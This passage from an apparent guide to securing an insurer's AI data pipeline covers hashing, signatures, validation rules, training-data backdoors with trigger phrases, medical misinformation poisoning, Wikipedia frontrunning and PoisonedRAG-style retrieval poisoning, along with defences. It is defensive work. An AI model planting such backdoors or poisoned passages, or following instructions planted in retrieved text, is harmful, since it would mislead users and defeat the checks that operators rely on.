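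Curators can avoid the problem by hosting the images themselves. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) describes a dataset hosted this way, which is possible because its maintainers understand the images to be in the public domain. They also replace images when necessary, so users still need to know which version they have. The curators of the insurer's dataset cannot host photographs that belong to other people.

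The insurer should therefore download the pictures once, keep the files and compute its own hashes. It can then detect any later change to its copy, but not a swap made before the download. Before hashing the files, it should check that they are really pictures, because an error page saved in place of a picture would pass every later hash check as long as it stayed unchanged. *Theia* (2026), which rebuilt another dataset from links, describes partial downloads and error pages saved under image names.

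### From a single hash to a public log

A single hash can be used to check one file for changes. The insurer needs to check 3 million files and know whose hashes it is using, which takes several more steps.

The manifest should include each picture's address, hash and caption. A SHA-256 hash takes up 32 bytes, so the hashes for 3 million pictures add up to 96 megabytes. The curators can hash the manifest itself to get a single 32-byte fingerprint for the whole dataset. If anyone swaps a picture, edits a caption, or adds or removes an entry, that fingerprint changes. *ScatSpotter* (2024), a dataset of photographs, uses such fingerprints as identifiers so that readers of a paper can confirm they have the version used in it.

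Hashes should cover the content that needs to stay unaltered. LAION-5B came with hashes of the links and captions but not of the pictures, so users could not detect a swapped picture with them.

A **Merkle tree** combines many hashes into one. For example, if a dataset has four pictures with hashes A, B, C and D, software hashes A and B together to get AB, C and D to get CD, and then AB and CD to get the root. To prove that the second picture belongs to the dataset, the curators only need to send A and CD. The recipient hashes the picture to get B, combines it with A and then with CD, and compares the result with the root.

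A Merkle tree detects the same tampering as a hash of the manifest, but it also lets an auditor quickly check one picture out of 3 million using 22 hashes, or 704 bytes, instead of the whole 96-megabyte list. Two organisations whose roots differ can work down the tree to find which pictures differ.

**Signature.** If the manifest and the links are on the same website, an attacker who gets into that website can replace both, and every hash will match. The curators can guard against this by signing the manifest or the root with a private key that they keep elsewhere. The insurer must get the matching public key by another route, such as the contract with the parts vendor, because the attacker could also replace a key published on the website.

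A signature does not show that a file is current. Someone could deliver Monday's parts table again on Tuesday, and the signature would still be valid. The vendor should put the date and a serial number inside the signed file, and the insurer should reject any table whose serial number is not higher than that of the last one it accepted.

A publisher, or a thief with the publisher's key, can sign two different manifests and give one to the insurer and the other to everyone else. To expose this, publishers can enter the fingerprint of each release in a public append-only log. The log's operator keeps the entries in a Merkle tree and regularly publishes the root. Anyone can ask for proof that today's tree contains all of yesterday's entries unchanged, so the operator cannot delete or rewrite an entry without detection.

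The insurer then accepts a manifest only if it is in the log, and the curators watch the log for releases they did not make. Web browsers already rely on such logs to expose fraudulent website certificates, and Carlini and colleagues propose the same approach for lists of links, captions and hashes. A log can reveal a bad release if somebody checks it, but cannot prevent one.

| Tampering | What reveals it | Condition |
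|---|---|---|
| A server returns a different picture | Hash of the picture | The curators hashed it before the swap |
| Someone adds, removes or relabels items | Hash of the manifest, or Merkle root | The insurer has the genuine hash or root |
| Someone replaces the data and the manifest together | Signature | The public key came by a separate route |
| Someone delivers an old release as new | Date and serial number in the signed file | The insurer compares them with the last delivery |
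| The insurer gets a different signed release from everyone else | Public log | The publisher or another user checks the log |
| The data was false before anyone hashed it | None of these | |

### Tools for signing data

Most of the available tools come from software development, and they differ in how well they suit data.

Sigstore is a free signing service that lets publishers sign files without having to guard a private key for years. A publisher logs in with an existing account, such as a work email address. Sigstore then issues a certificate, valid for a few minutes, that links a temporary key to that account, and it records the signature in a public log. Sigstore can sign any file, including a dataset manifest. But anyone with an account can make a valid signature, so the insurer has to check that the signature belongs to the curators' account.

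The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has a tool for signing models. It hashes every file in a model's folder, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest, either through Sigstore or with the publisher's own key. The same procedure would work for a folder of data files. For a dataset published as links to images, the signature would cover only the list of links, and the curators would still have to hash the images.

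An attestation is a signed statement about how something was produced. An attestation in the common in-toto format contains a file's hash and a claim about that file, for instance that it passed a security scan. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a set of requirements for trustworthy software builds. Its provenance attestation lists the system that built a file, the instructions it followed and the inputs it used. The insurer could record how it cleaned its wiki pages in the same way, with the exported page as the input and the cleaned text as the result.

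*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) concludes that SLSA and Sigstore largely overlook problems specific to AI, such as the lineage of data. An organization that applied them to its data would therefore have to work out many of the details itself.

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) maintains a standard for attaching signed records, called content credentials, to individual pictures, videos and sound recordings. Each credential records which camera or program created the file and what edits followed. This could help the curators tell photographs from generated images, but not check captions or decide which pictures belong in the dataset. Websites often strip credentials when they resize pictures, so a missing credential is not suspicious. An attacker could also poison the dataset by placing a genuine photograph with a valid credential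 under somebody else's caption.

Carlini and colleagues' findings suggest that publishers and users of datasets rarely take even the first step of publishing and checking hashes. Before the researchers contacted the maintainers, only two of the ten datasets, PubFig and FaceScrub, came with hashes of the images. For each of these, only one of the six most popular download scripts checked the hashes, and for PubFig the user had to run the check separately. The maintainers of six more datasets then published hashes, and img2dataset, the tool behind about three quarters of the requests to the researchers' domains, added an option to verify them. But the three datasets from 2023, released after the first version of the paper, still had no hashes.

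Signing data takes publishers more work than providing hashes, so the insurer should expect most outside data to arrive unsigned. It can still sign its own manifest when it stores a snapshot, which protects the data from then on. For the parts table, the insurer can get stronger protection by using the contract to require the vendor to sign the data.

### What a valid signature leaves open

A publisher can sign false content without knowing it, because an attacker can often plant the content before it is first hashed. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) found comment sections on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from a recent web crawl. Anyone who can post there can add text before a curator collects, hashes and signs the page. A related attack, frontrunning, times an edit to land just before a scheduled copy of a site such as Wikipedia.

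Someone may also steal the key. Suppose the parts vendor discovers in June that an intruder copied its private key in March. The insurer can no longer tell from the signatures which tables since March are genuine, and the dates inside the files don't help because the thief can write any date. If the vendor used a public log, the entries from before the theft are still reliable, and the vendor can compare the later ones with its own records. Without a log, the insurer has only its own record of what arrived and when. The temporary keys in Sigstore reduce this risk, but an intruder who takes over the publisher's account can still sign in the publisher's name.

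The hardest case to detect is a compromised pipeline that signs its own bad output. Each night a program at the vendor merges the manufacturers' prices, writes the table and signs it. An intruder who alters the merging step doesn't need the key, because the program signs the wrong table as usual and the insurer's checks all succeed. An attestation that names the version of the program that ran can reveal an unexpected version, if a separate system writes the attestation. It doesn't help if the intruder tampered with the inputs or with the system that writes the attestations.

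Another option is to have two separate machines process the same inputs and compare the hashes of the results. This works only if the program gives exactly the same output each time, and both machines would repeat any error in the inputs.

A valid signature is a good reason to accept a file for further checks, but not to use it straight away. A failed signature is more informative, and whatever the cause, the insurer should not use the file until the vendor has explained the failure.

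### Proving which data a model was trained on

These checks apply to data before training. A company that buys a fine-tuned model may also want evidence that the supplier trained it on the agreed dataset. Even if the supplier publishes a hash of the dataset and a hash of the model, the hashes don't show that the model was trained on that dataset.

Tan and colleagues propose connecting them with attestations. For each training run, the developer signs a statement that lists the datasets with their versions or hashes, the sampling method, the training code, the software environment and the main settings. The statement also contains the hash of the finished model, so nobody can attach the statement to a different model. Before a model enters a company's systems, a checkpoint verifies the signatures, scans the files for harmful code, then allows, quarantines or blocks the model. If an outside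 supplier trained the insurer's adapter and sent it without a signed statement, the checkpoint would quarantine it and record what was missing.

Tan and colleagues set out how they would test the proposal, including how long the checks take and how often they stop harmless files, but they report no measurements yet. They also acknowledge that scanning cannot reliably find a model with subtle planted behaviour. Like a bill of materials that the developer fills in, the statement still relies on the developer's word.

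A zero-knowledge proof could remove the need to take the developer's word. It is a mathematical proof that convinces someone a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, use such proofs to show that a model resulted from a declared training procedure on a particular dataset, while the data stays secret. The method has five steps:

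1. The developer builds a Merkle tree over the training examples, with each example's source and licence included in its hash, and publishes the root along with hashes of the starting model and the training settings.
2. During training, the developer draws batches of examples. Either it publishes the random seed, so that anyone can work out which examples it chose, or it keeps the choice secret and proves only that each example is in the tree.
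3. For each training step, the developer produces a proof that the new parameters follow from the old ones, the batch and the declared settings.
4. Software combines these proofs into a single one.
5. The customer checks the final proof against the published hashes.

The final proof took up 4.1 megabytes, and a customer could check it on a laptop in 0.18 seconds. Producing it takes the developer far more computation. On a server with two to four large graphics processors, proving one step took 16.8 seconds for a small adapter and 31.2 seconds for one twice the size. Doubling the length of the texts raised the time for the small adapter to 40 seconds. At 16.8 seconds each, 10,000 steps would take about 47 hours if the server proved them one after another, and combining the proofs took another 8.7 minutes on four processors. The model also got slightly worse at predicting text, by 2.2% on the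 standard measure (perplexity), because the proof system needs simplified arithmetic.

For the insurer, one pass through 3 million captioned pictures in batches of 64 would take 46,875 steps, or about nine days of proving at the same speed. This estimate is rough because the main experiments used only text, and the result tables break the times down by adapter size and text length but not by the size of the underlying model. The paper's figures are also not fully consistent. A pass through its largest training mix, 200,000 examples in batches of 64, should take 3,125 steps, but the paper reports passes of 10,000. Other researchers should reproduce the proving times before anyone plans around them.

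The method is practical only for adapters. Akgül and colleagues say that proving the training of a full model still takes too much computation, so the developer of the insurer's licensed model could not use it to show what that model was trained on. The proof also shows only that the examples were in the published tree. If the developer put poisoned examples in the tree, or entered a false source or licence, the proof would still succeed. The customer cannot check for this by comparing the root with one that the dataset's curators signed, because the developer's hashes cover the cleaned examples together with the added details. The two roots would therefore differ even if the developer were honest.

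The insurer has little use for such a proof while it trains its own adapter, because it can keep records of each run. If it hired an outside company to train the adapter, it could ask for a signed statement now and reserve the right to inspect the data and repeat part of the run.

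## Checking content before it is used

A genuine, unaltered file can still contain wrong prices or poisoned pictures, so the insurer also has to check the contents. It should run the quickest checks first. A program can confirm in seconds that a table has the right columns and a plausible number of rows. If the table fails, nobody needs to spend an hour comparing its prices with invoices. A sensible order is to check the format, check ranges and row counts, compare the data with earlier deliveries, look for duplicates, compare the data with independent sources, and finally search for planted items.

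### Rules for the price table

Suppose that about 2,000 of the 200,000 prices change on an ordinary night, 40 of them by more than 25%. The insurer could start with these rules:

| Check | Rule | If the rule fails | Typical false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | The table has the seven expected columns, and every price is a number | Reject the table | The vendor adds a harmless column |
| Missing values | Every row has a part number and a price | Reject the table | The vendor lists a part before setting its price |
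| Range | Every price is between $0.05 and $25,000 | Set the row aside | An electric car's battery costs $28,000 |
| Row count | The count is close to the recent average | Warn at a difference of 900 rows, hold the table at 1,200 | A manufacturer publishes the parts for a new car |
| Single prices | No price has moved by more than 25% since last night | Keep the old price until someone has checked the new one | A manufacturer sells off old stock |
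| Whole table | At most 10% of prices have changed since last night | Hold the table | Manufacturers revise all their prices in January |
| Duplicates | Each part number appears once | Set both rows aside | Two manufacturers use the same part number |

If the vendor started including a 20% tax, almost every price would stay within the range, and none would move by more than 25%. Only the whole-table rule would catch the change, because all 200,000 prices would move at once. The insurer could instead lower the limit for single prices to 10%, but if 400 prices move that far on an ordinary night and each takes a minute to check, the daily work would grow from 40 minutes to almost seven hours.

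The row-count limits follow an example in *Automating Large-Scale Data Quality Verification* (Schelter, Lange and colleagues, 2018), the paper that describes Amazon's open-source tool Deequ. In that example, the check issues a warning when the size of a delivery is more than three standard deviations from the average of earlier ones, and an error when it is more than four. The standard deviation measures how widely figures usually spread around their average. If it is 300 rows for the price table, a delivery triggers a warning when it is more than 900 rows above or below the average, and an error when it is more than 1,200.

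If row counts followed a bell curve, the warning would go off by chance about once a year and the error about once in 43 years. Real deliveries are less regular, and a manufacturer launching a new car may add 3,000 rows in one night. The insurer should tolerate a few such false alarms, because widening the limit to 3,000 rows would also let through a table missing a small manufacturer.

False alarms add up as the insurer adds rules. With 50 independent rules that each go off wrongly on 1% of nights, at least one will go off on about 40% of nights, and staff will soon approve tables without looking. *Moving Fast With Broken Data*, a paper about data checks at Meta, describes the same problem for models that the company retrains on new data. Blocking too many deliveries leaves old models in service, while blocking too few lets broken data through. The peer-reviewed version, *Automatic and Precise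 Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023), reports a method whose precision, the share of alarms that are real, averaged 2.1 times that of an earlier method. The test used one company's data, so the insurer should not expect the same gain.

### How software suggests rules

For a single table, the insurer can write its rules by hand. A company with hundreds of tables needs software that suggests them.

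TensorFlow Data Validation, an open-source library from Google, calculates statistics for existing data and uses them to derive a schema, a description of the columns and the values each may contain. It then compares every new delivery with the schema and lists the differences. TensorFlow (2018) tells developers to correct the data or, if the change is legitimate, to update the schema. A new manufacturer's name in the price table would be a legitimate change.

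Fast Forward Labs' *Two Approaches for Data Validation in ML Production* (2019) adds that the software proposes updates to the schema, which users can accept by clicking a button. This is convenient, but an employee in a hurry can accept an update that makes the schema treat erroneous data as valid. The insurer should record who accepted each update and why.

Google's system also tests the training code by feeding it artificial data generated from the schema, according to ACM Queue's *The Morning Paper*. If the schema allowed a price of zero and the insurer's program divided by the price, such a test could expose the fault before a real zero arrived.

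Deequ starts with a table about which it knows only the column names. It reads the data up to three times, first to find each column's type, its share of missing values and its approximate number of distinct values, then to calculate minimums, maximums and averages for the numeric columns. On the third pass it counts how often each value occurs in columns with few distinct values. Simple rules of thumb turn these results into suggestions:

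- If a column has no missing values, Deequ suggests that it should never have any.
- If some values are missing, it calculates a confidence interval for the share that is present and suggests the lower end as the minimum.
- If almost every value is different, as with part numbers, it suggests that all of them must be.
- If a numeric column contains no negative values, it suggests allowing none.
- If a column has only a few distinct values, such as three currencies, it suggests allowing only those.

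Schelter and colleagues expect a person to review the suggestions, because a rule that fits the current data may not fit later data. The data may also already contain an error when the software learns from it. If the vendor had been including tax for a year, both tools would treat the higher prices as normal.

The checks should run before any program repairs the data. *Deequ data quality validation for machine learning pipelines* points out that developers commonly replace missing entries with default values, which can change a model's predictions unexpectedly. If a program at the insurer replaced missing prices with the average price before the checks ran, the rule against missing values would never fail.

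### Duplicates and independent sources

Exact duplicates are easy to find by comparing hashes. Near-duplicates, such as two photographs that differ only in size, need fuzzier methods like perceptual hashes or software that groups similar items. The NSA recommends removing both kinds from training data because repeated items can distort what a model learns. Removing duplicates also hinders an attacker who copies the same poisoned item many times, but it won't stop one who makes each copy different.

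All the checks so far compare the data with itself or with its own past. Schelter and colleagues distinguish possible values from true ones. For example, "blue" is a valid entry in a colour column even if the product is red. Finding such an error requires a second source. The insurer already has one for its prices, since garages send it invoices for finished repairs. Comparing 200 prices with recent invoices each week would show whether the vendor's prices include tax, even if they have included it from the first day.

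The second source must be independent. A rival vendor that gets its prices from the same manufacturers will repeat their mistakes. Carlini and colleagues suggest accepting a web image and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites, so that an attacker would have to control many of them. The NSA repeats this advice. But websites copy from one another, so matching pairs may all come from one source. The insurer would also lose much of its dataset, because many good photographs appear on only one site.

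### How few planted items are enough

Rules and comparisons work well for errors that affect many rows. But an attacker may need to change only a few hundred items, as Alexandra Souly and colleagues found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*.

The researchers trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained models of every size on about 20 tokens (words or word fragments) per parameter, and some of the smaller models on half or double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data and ran every combination three times, which produced 72 models.

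The researchers tried to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger phrase and then 400 to 900 random tokens. A model that had learned the backdoor would write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. The researchers measured the perplexity of the text after the trigger, which is how improbable that text was, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a success.

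The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. That model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one, but this did not protect it.

The researchers found the same pattern when they fine-tuned finished models, which is closer to what the insurer does. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. Without the trigger, the model still refused harmful requests and did about as well on standard tests as a model without the backdoor.

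These results conflict with an NSA recommendation, published five months earlier, to add clean data until it outnumbers the poisoned examples and the model "forgets" them. Mixing in more clean data did not help in these experiments. Training on clean data afterwards did weaken a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German, but the effect was slow and varied with how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned examples.

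The number 250 is not a general threshold. Souly and colleagues did not show that their backdoors survive the full training that turns a raw model into a commercial chatbot, and they did not try to get poisoned documents into anyone else's dataset. They tested simple behaviours. A more complicated one, such as underestimating repairs for one make of car, might need more examples. The insurer trains on captioned pictures instead of plain text, and its dataset is 30 times the size of the largest used in the fine-tuning tests.

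### Looking for them by hand

Still, 250 is useful for estimating what an inspection could find. If the insurer's dataset contained 250 planted pictures among 3 million, they would make up 0.0083% of it. The chance that a random sample of 1,000 contains at least one is 1 − (1 − 250/3,000,000)^1,000, or about 8%. For a 95% chance, the insurer would have to inspect about 36,000 pictures, which would take 100 hours at ten seconds each.

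Even this assumes that the inspector recognises every planted picture on sight. If inspectors notice only half of them, the sample has to be twice as large. A sample of 36,000 would contain about three planted pictures on average, so the insurer would learn that somebody had attacked the dataset but would still have to find the other 247.

Random samples are much better at finding common faults than rare ones. If 1% of the captions are wrong, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of containing at least one wrong caption. The insurer should therefore inspect a few hundred random items in every new dataset and look more closely at groups that an attacker could control, such as all the pictures from a recently registered domain.

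### What automatic detection can do

Software can inspect all 3 million items and can easily detect some poison. The gibberish in Souly's experiment would stand out to any program that measures how probable a text is. Fluent, false text is harder to detect.

Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, replaced 0.001% of the tokens in The Pile, a public collection of training text, with medical misinformation. Models trained on the altered data were more likely to make harmful medical errors, yet did as well as clean models on the usual medical benchmarks. According to the paper's figures for false claims about vaccines, quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, 2,000 articles, or one million tokens out of 100 billion, increased harmful content by 4.8%.

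Alber and colleagues checked the models' answers against a knowledge graph instead of trying to find the false articles in the training data. A knowledge graph is a database that stores facts as links between things, such as a drug and the disease it treats. The check caught 91.9% of the harmful content. Its F1 score, which combines that share with the share of flagged items that were harmful, was 85.7%. These figures imply that roughly one flagged item in five was harmless.

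The insurer could use this method for questions about parts. With a catalogue that links each part to the cars it fits, a program could check the assistant's claim that a certain bumper fits a certain car, but it could not check how badly a door in a photograph is damaged. The method also leaves the poisoned model in service, so the checks have to keep working for as long as the insurer uses that model.

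Filtering the training data also has limits. Souly and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which Bouaziz and colleagues taught a model to give a chosen response to a secret prompt. Neither the prompt nor the response appeared in the training data, so a filter that searched for either would have found nothing.

A filter can still be worth using if the insurer can do without some of its data. Suppose a detector catches 90% of planted pictures and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. In the insurer's dataset it would flag 225 planted pictures and about 30,000 clean ones. Reviewing them all would take 84 hours, but the insurer could delete them instead and lose about 1% of its data. The 25 planted pictures that remain might be too few to matter, although an attacker who can test pictures against the detector would plant only ones it misses. The same approach would not suit the price table, because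 deleting 1% of the rows would leave 2,000 parts without a price.

### Frontrunning and the holding period

Wikipedia's editors often undo a malicious edit within minutes, but an attacker can get around them by frontrunning, which means making the edit just before the page is copied. Developers usually train models on a periodic copy of the whole encyclopedia, and malicious text in that copy stays there even if an editor removes it from the live page five minutes later.

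The attacker has to know when the program will reach a particular article. When Carlini and colleagues studied Wikipedia, it copied its English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month, and several programs worked through the articles in a fixed order at a steady speed. An article copied six hours after the start one time would therefore be copied about six hours after the start the next time. Wikipedia does not publish the exact time for each article, but the researchers worked it out by checking which edits were in the last copy and which came too late. Their predictions were accurate to within an hour on average.

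"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" examined 18 months of Wikipedia edits and found that about 32% of reversions of bad edits took more than an hour. It combined this with how accurately an attacker could predict when articles would be copied, and estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. The estimate was higher for 22 of the 35 other languages studied, with a maximum of 25.3%. Smaller editions take less time to copy, which makes the timing easier to predict.

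The 6.5% is an average over all articles and assumes that the attacker edits each one once, without blocks or limits on the number of edits. The researchers also chose the best timing with hindsight, but they counted an attempt as a failure whenever the edit might have come too late, and they did not allow second attempts. They say nobody is likely to reach 6.5% in practice. The NSA's guidance repeats the figure without stating these assumptions.

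The 6.5% figure makes more sense as the chance that one well-timed edit gets into the copy, or about one in 15. An attacker would need roughly 3,850 edits to place 250 poisoned articles, and Wikipedia's editors would probably notice that many. Falsifying a single article would take far fewer edits.

A holding period is a fixed delay between receiving new data and using it, so that errors and tampering can surface. Carlini and colleagues propose that Wikipedia copy each article, wait, apply any corrections that trusted editors made in the meantime, and then release the copy. If Wikipedia instead released the latest text at the end of the wait, an attacker could time an edit for that moment. In their data, editors reverted 50% of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within one day.

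These percentages include only edits that somebody eventually reverted. Bad edits that nobody noticed are missing from the data, so a one-day wait removes less than 90% of all bad edits. The wait also helps less with rarely read articles and with small changes that look correct to a human reader.

The insurer has to weigh this protection against the cost of using old data, which differs between its sources:

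| Source | Holding period | Who might find an error in that time | Cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image dataset | 30 days | The curators and other users | Almost none |
| Parts prices | 1 day | The vendor, or staff who compare prices with invoices | About 1% of prices are out of date |
| Wiki | 1 day | Colleagues who read the page | The assistant gives the old rule for a day |
| Live web pages | None | Nobody | A safety recall could reach the handler late |

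Holding the price table for a week before use would leave up to 7% of prices out of date in normal times and nearly all of them after the January revision. Holding it for a day seems reasonable if somebody checks the prices during that time. Otherwise, the insurer gets old prices and no protection. Releasing the table to a few claims handlers first gives the insurer another chance to find errors.

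Waiting wouldn't help much with live web pages, even if the insurer could accept the delay. Khodayari and colleagues found that most of the planted instructions they could trace had already been online a year earlier.

### Telling drift from an attack

When a check fails, someone has to find out why. The NSA's rule of thumb is that a gradual change suggests drift and an abrupt one suggests an attack. The insurer can start with this rule, but it can be misleading in several ways.

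Most abrupt changes in business data are harmless. Suppose the price table jumps 20 times a year because of new cars, price revisions and format changes, and somebody attacks it once in ten years. Even if 90% of attacks cause a sudden jump, over ten years the insurer would see 200 harmless jumps and an average of 0.9 malicious ones, so the chance that any given jump is an attack would be less than one in 200. The NSA may be right that attackers often want quick results, but that doesn't mean a quick change is probably an attack.

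A patient attacker can also imitate drift. Someone with access to one manufacturer's prices could raise them by 0.5% every night. After 30 nights they would be 16% higher, but no price would have moved by more than 25%. If the manufacturer supplies 5% of the parts, the whole-table rule would not catch the increase either. To catch it, the insurer has to compare each manufacturer's average price with snapshots from a month ago and a year ago. A limit of 5% a month would catch the attack after about ten nights.

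The rule is least useful for backdoors, because they may cause no visible change. The poisoned models in Souly's and Alber's experiments did about as well as clean ones on standard tests. An insurer that watched only the assistant's overall accuracy would see neither drift nor a jump.

The pattern of a change is often more informative than its speed. If every price has risen by exactly 20%, the vendor has probably added tax. If the rise is limited to one manufacturer's prices, or to the parts that one garage uses most, the insurer should check who supplied those rows and who benefits from them. It should ask the vendor about the change by phone, using a number from the contract, since an intruder might also control the vendor's email. Until it has an explanation, it should keep using the last table that passed the checks, whether it suspects an attack or a mistake.

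## Keeping sources of different trust apart

Content checks will miss some bad items, so the insurer also needs to limit what those items can affect. It can keep sources in separate indexes, cap how much any one source contributes to an answer, attach a trust label to every piece of data, and stop the assistant from treating retrieved text as instructions.

Mixing sources of different trust in one index is dangerous. Suppose the insurer wants the convenience of a single search and copies 500 public repair guides into the same index as its 40,000 wiki pages, although its own register forbids this. A handler then asks how long a customer has to report a claim. Because the search ranks passages only by similarity, a reader's comment under a repair guide can rank above the wiki page on deadlines. The model can't reliably tell that the claims department wrote one passage and a stranger wrote the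 other, so it may rely on the stranger's comment or follow an instruction in it.

### Poisoned retrieval

An attacker needs far fewer items to mislead a retrieval system than to plant a behaviour during training, because the search picks out the few passages closest to the question. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) chose 100 factual questions and a wrong answer for each, then added five texts per question to a database of 2.7 million Wikipedia passages. The system gave the chosen wrong answer to 97% of the questions, even though the simulated attacker could not see the database or test the search software or the model. Each planted text only had to resemble the question closely enough to be found and make the wrong answer sound plausible.

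The test's settings helped the attack because the system retrieved only five passages per question, so the planted texts could take every place. On another set of questions, the researchers retrieved 50 passages, of which about 10% were planted. The success rate fell from 99% to 41%, which is still high for such a small share. The models date from 2023, and current ones may be better at detecting disagreement between passages, but that would not help when all the retrieved passages are false.

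Simple defences did little. Removing exact duplicates had no effect because every planted text was different. Rewording the question before the search lowered the attack's success rate only from 97% to 87%. Looking for improbable text did not work either, because the planted passages were fluent.

The insurer would also be unlikely to notice such an attack in everyday use. When Zou and colleagues asked 1,000 unrelated questions, the search returned planted text for 0.3% of them, and none of the answers changed. Inspecting a random sample would probably miss the planted passages too, just as it would miss planted pictures.

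*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes attacks that use even fewer planted texts, just one per question, and reports that they outperform earlier attacks.

### Separate indexes and limits on each source

If the insurer keeps the repair guides in a separate index, it can choose which index to search for each kind of question. Questions about deadlines would go only to the wiki. For questions that need both, the insurer could reserve three of five places for the wiki and two for the guides, so planted guides could never fill more than two.

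Keeping the two sources in separate indexes means maintaining both and running two searches. When one source has nothing useful, its reserved places go to weak passages. If the program that sorts questions picks the wrong index, the assistant won't find the answer.

Separate indexes don't help if the bad page is in the wiki. Because a wiki page yields about five passages, a single altered page could fill all five places. The insurer could allow only one passage per page, so that an attacker would have to alter several pages. It could instead allow only one passage per editor, so that the attacker would have to take over several accounts. For websites, the limit should apply to the whole site, though an attacker can get around it by setting up more sites.

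Limits also remove useful text. The wiki's 60-day reporting deadline and the footnote that makes an exception for policies sold before 2024 may be in different passages of the same page. With a limit of one passage per page, the assistant could retrieve the deadline without the footnote. The insurer can reduce this problem by counting neighbouring passages as one.

A stricter method prevents passages from influencing one another. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposes RobustRAG, which asks the model the same question once for each retrieved passage and then combines the answers. For multiple-choice questions, it takes a vote. Suppose seven of ten passages lead to the correct answer, "60 days", and three to "30 days". A single planted passage can at worst replace one correct vote and make the result six to four, so the answer stays the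 same. Two planted passages could produce a tie.

Free-text answers are harder to count, because "60 days" and "two months" may mean the same thing. One version of RobustRAG extracts the keywords from each answer, discards those that appear in too few answers, and asks the model to write a final answer from the rest. Each keyword counts only once per answer, so repeating it in a planted passage does not give that passage more influence. Another version gives the model each passage separately and adds up the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next word or part of a word.

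With Mistral-7B, a small open model, the keyword version correctly answered 71% of 100 questions about recent news when nobody attacked it. Ordinary retrieval scored 69%, and the model without any documents scored 8%. For 38% of the questions, the researchers could prove that the answer would stay correct whatever an attacker wrote in one of the ten passages. This guarantee holds even against adaptive attackers, who design their attack around the defence. Ordinary retrieval offers no such guarantee.

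In tests with actual attacks on the same model and questions, planted instructions produced the attacker's answer 66% of the time with ordinary retrieval and 15% with RobustRAG's keyword version. RobustRAG took between 1.16 and 3.65 times as long as ordinary retrieval. It also did worse at long answers such as short biographies, where the model's score out of 100 fell from 78.4 to 71.2 with one version and to 64.8 with another.

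RobustRAG counts passages regardless of who wrote them. Its guarantee falls to zero when an attacker controls five of the ten passages, which is easy if all five can come from one wiki page. The insurer would therefore first need to limit how many passages each source can supply. Voting also favors the answer that most passages support, even if it is out of date. On the day the claims manager extends the deadline to 60 days, one page may give the new rule and six older pages the old one. The old rule would win the vote, so the insurer should remove outdated pages before relying on this method.

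### Trust labels and the lowest-trust rule

Limits control how much a source contributes, but the insurer also needs to know which sources each answer came from. It can attach a label with the source and trust tier to every passage when it builds the index. As with provenance records, most of the work is making sure every program passes the labels on. A separate program has to store the labels and control what the assistant may do. If the labels are only in the prompt, the model may fail to apply them or may trust a planted passage that is written to look official.

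That program needs a rule for answers that draw on several sources. In 1977 Kenneth Biba published a model for protecting data from corruption, which sorts programs and data into levels of integrity, or trustworthiness. In its strict form, a program may not read data below its own level or change data above it. Under this rule, an assistant that can make payments could never open a web page. The more flexible low-water mark variant lets a program read less trusted data but lowers the program's own level to match. Everything the program writes afterwards gets that lower level, so an output takes the lowest trust level among its inputs.

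Suppose the insurer lets the assistant pay claims of up to $500, but only if the decision to pay is in tier 2 or better. A handler has confirmed that a customer's headlamp is broken, and the assistant has to decide whether to pay for a new one. According to the wiki, the insurer doesn't pay for parts that the manufacturer is replacing for free under a safety recall. The assistant checks a website that lists recalled parts and doesn't find the headlamp.

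| Item | Source | Trust tier |
|---|---|---|
| The headlamp costs $400 | Vendor's price table | 1 |
| The insurer does not pay for recalled parts | Wiki | 2 |
| The headlamp has not been recalled | Live web page | 3 |
| Decision: pay $400 | All of the above | 3 |

The decision falls to tier 3, and the payment program rejects it. The assistant can still show a handler the draft decision with a link to the web page. If the assistant had used only the price table and the wiki, the decision would be in tier 2 and the payment could go ahead.

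This rule is strict because any part of a model's input can influence any part of its output. Nobody can be sure that the web page affected only one of the three facts, since a planted sentence on the page could also have changed the amount.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies the same rule with two levels, trusted and untrusted. It also describes a more detailed label that lists everyone who could have written the data. Unlike a tier number, this list shows a reviewer whom to suspect. When a program combines two items, the new label includes the writers of both. The label on the headlamp decision would list the vendor and its manufacturers, every employee with a wiki account, and the owner of the website.

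### When everything sinks to the lowest tier

This rule can lower a label but never raise it. Suppose one answer in ten uses a web page. If the assistant writes a weekly summary of 50 answers, there is a 99.5% chance that at least one is in tier 3, which puts the whole summary in tier 3. If a handler copies part of the summary into a wiki page, that page falls to tier 3 too, along with every later answer that uses it, so after a few months the assistant could hardly pay any claims.

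Designers of secure computer systems met the same problem with secrecy labels in the 1960s. Under one early rule, a dictionary became top secret if someone consulted it while writing a top-secret report.

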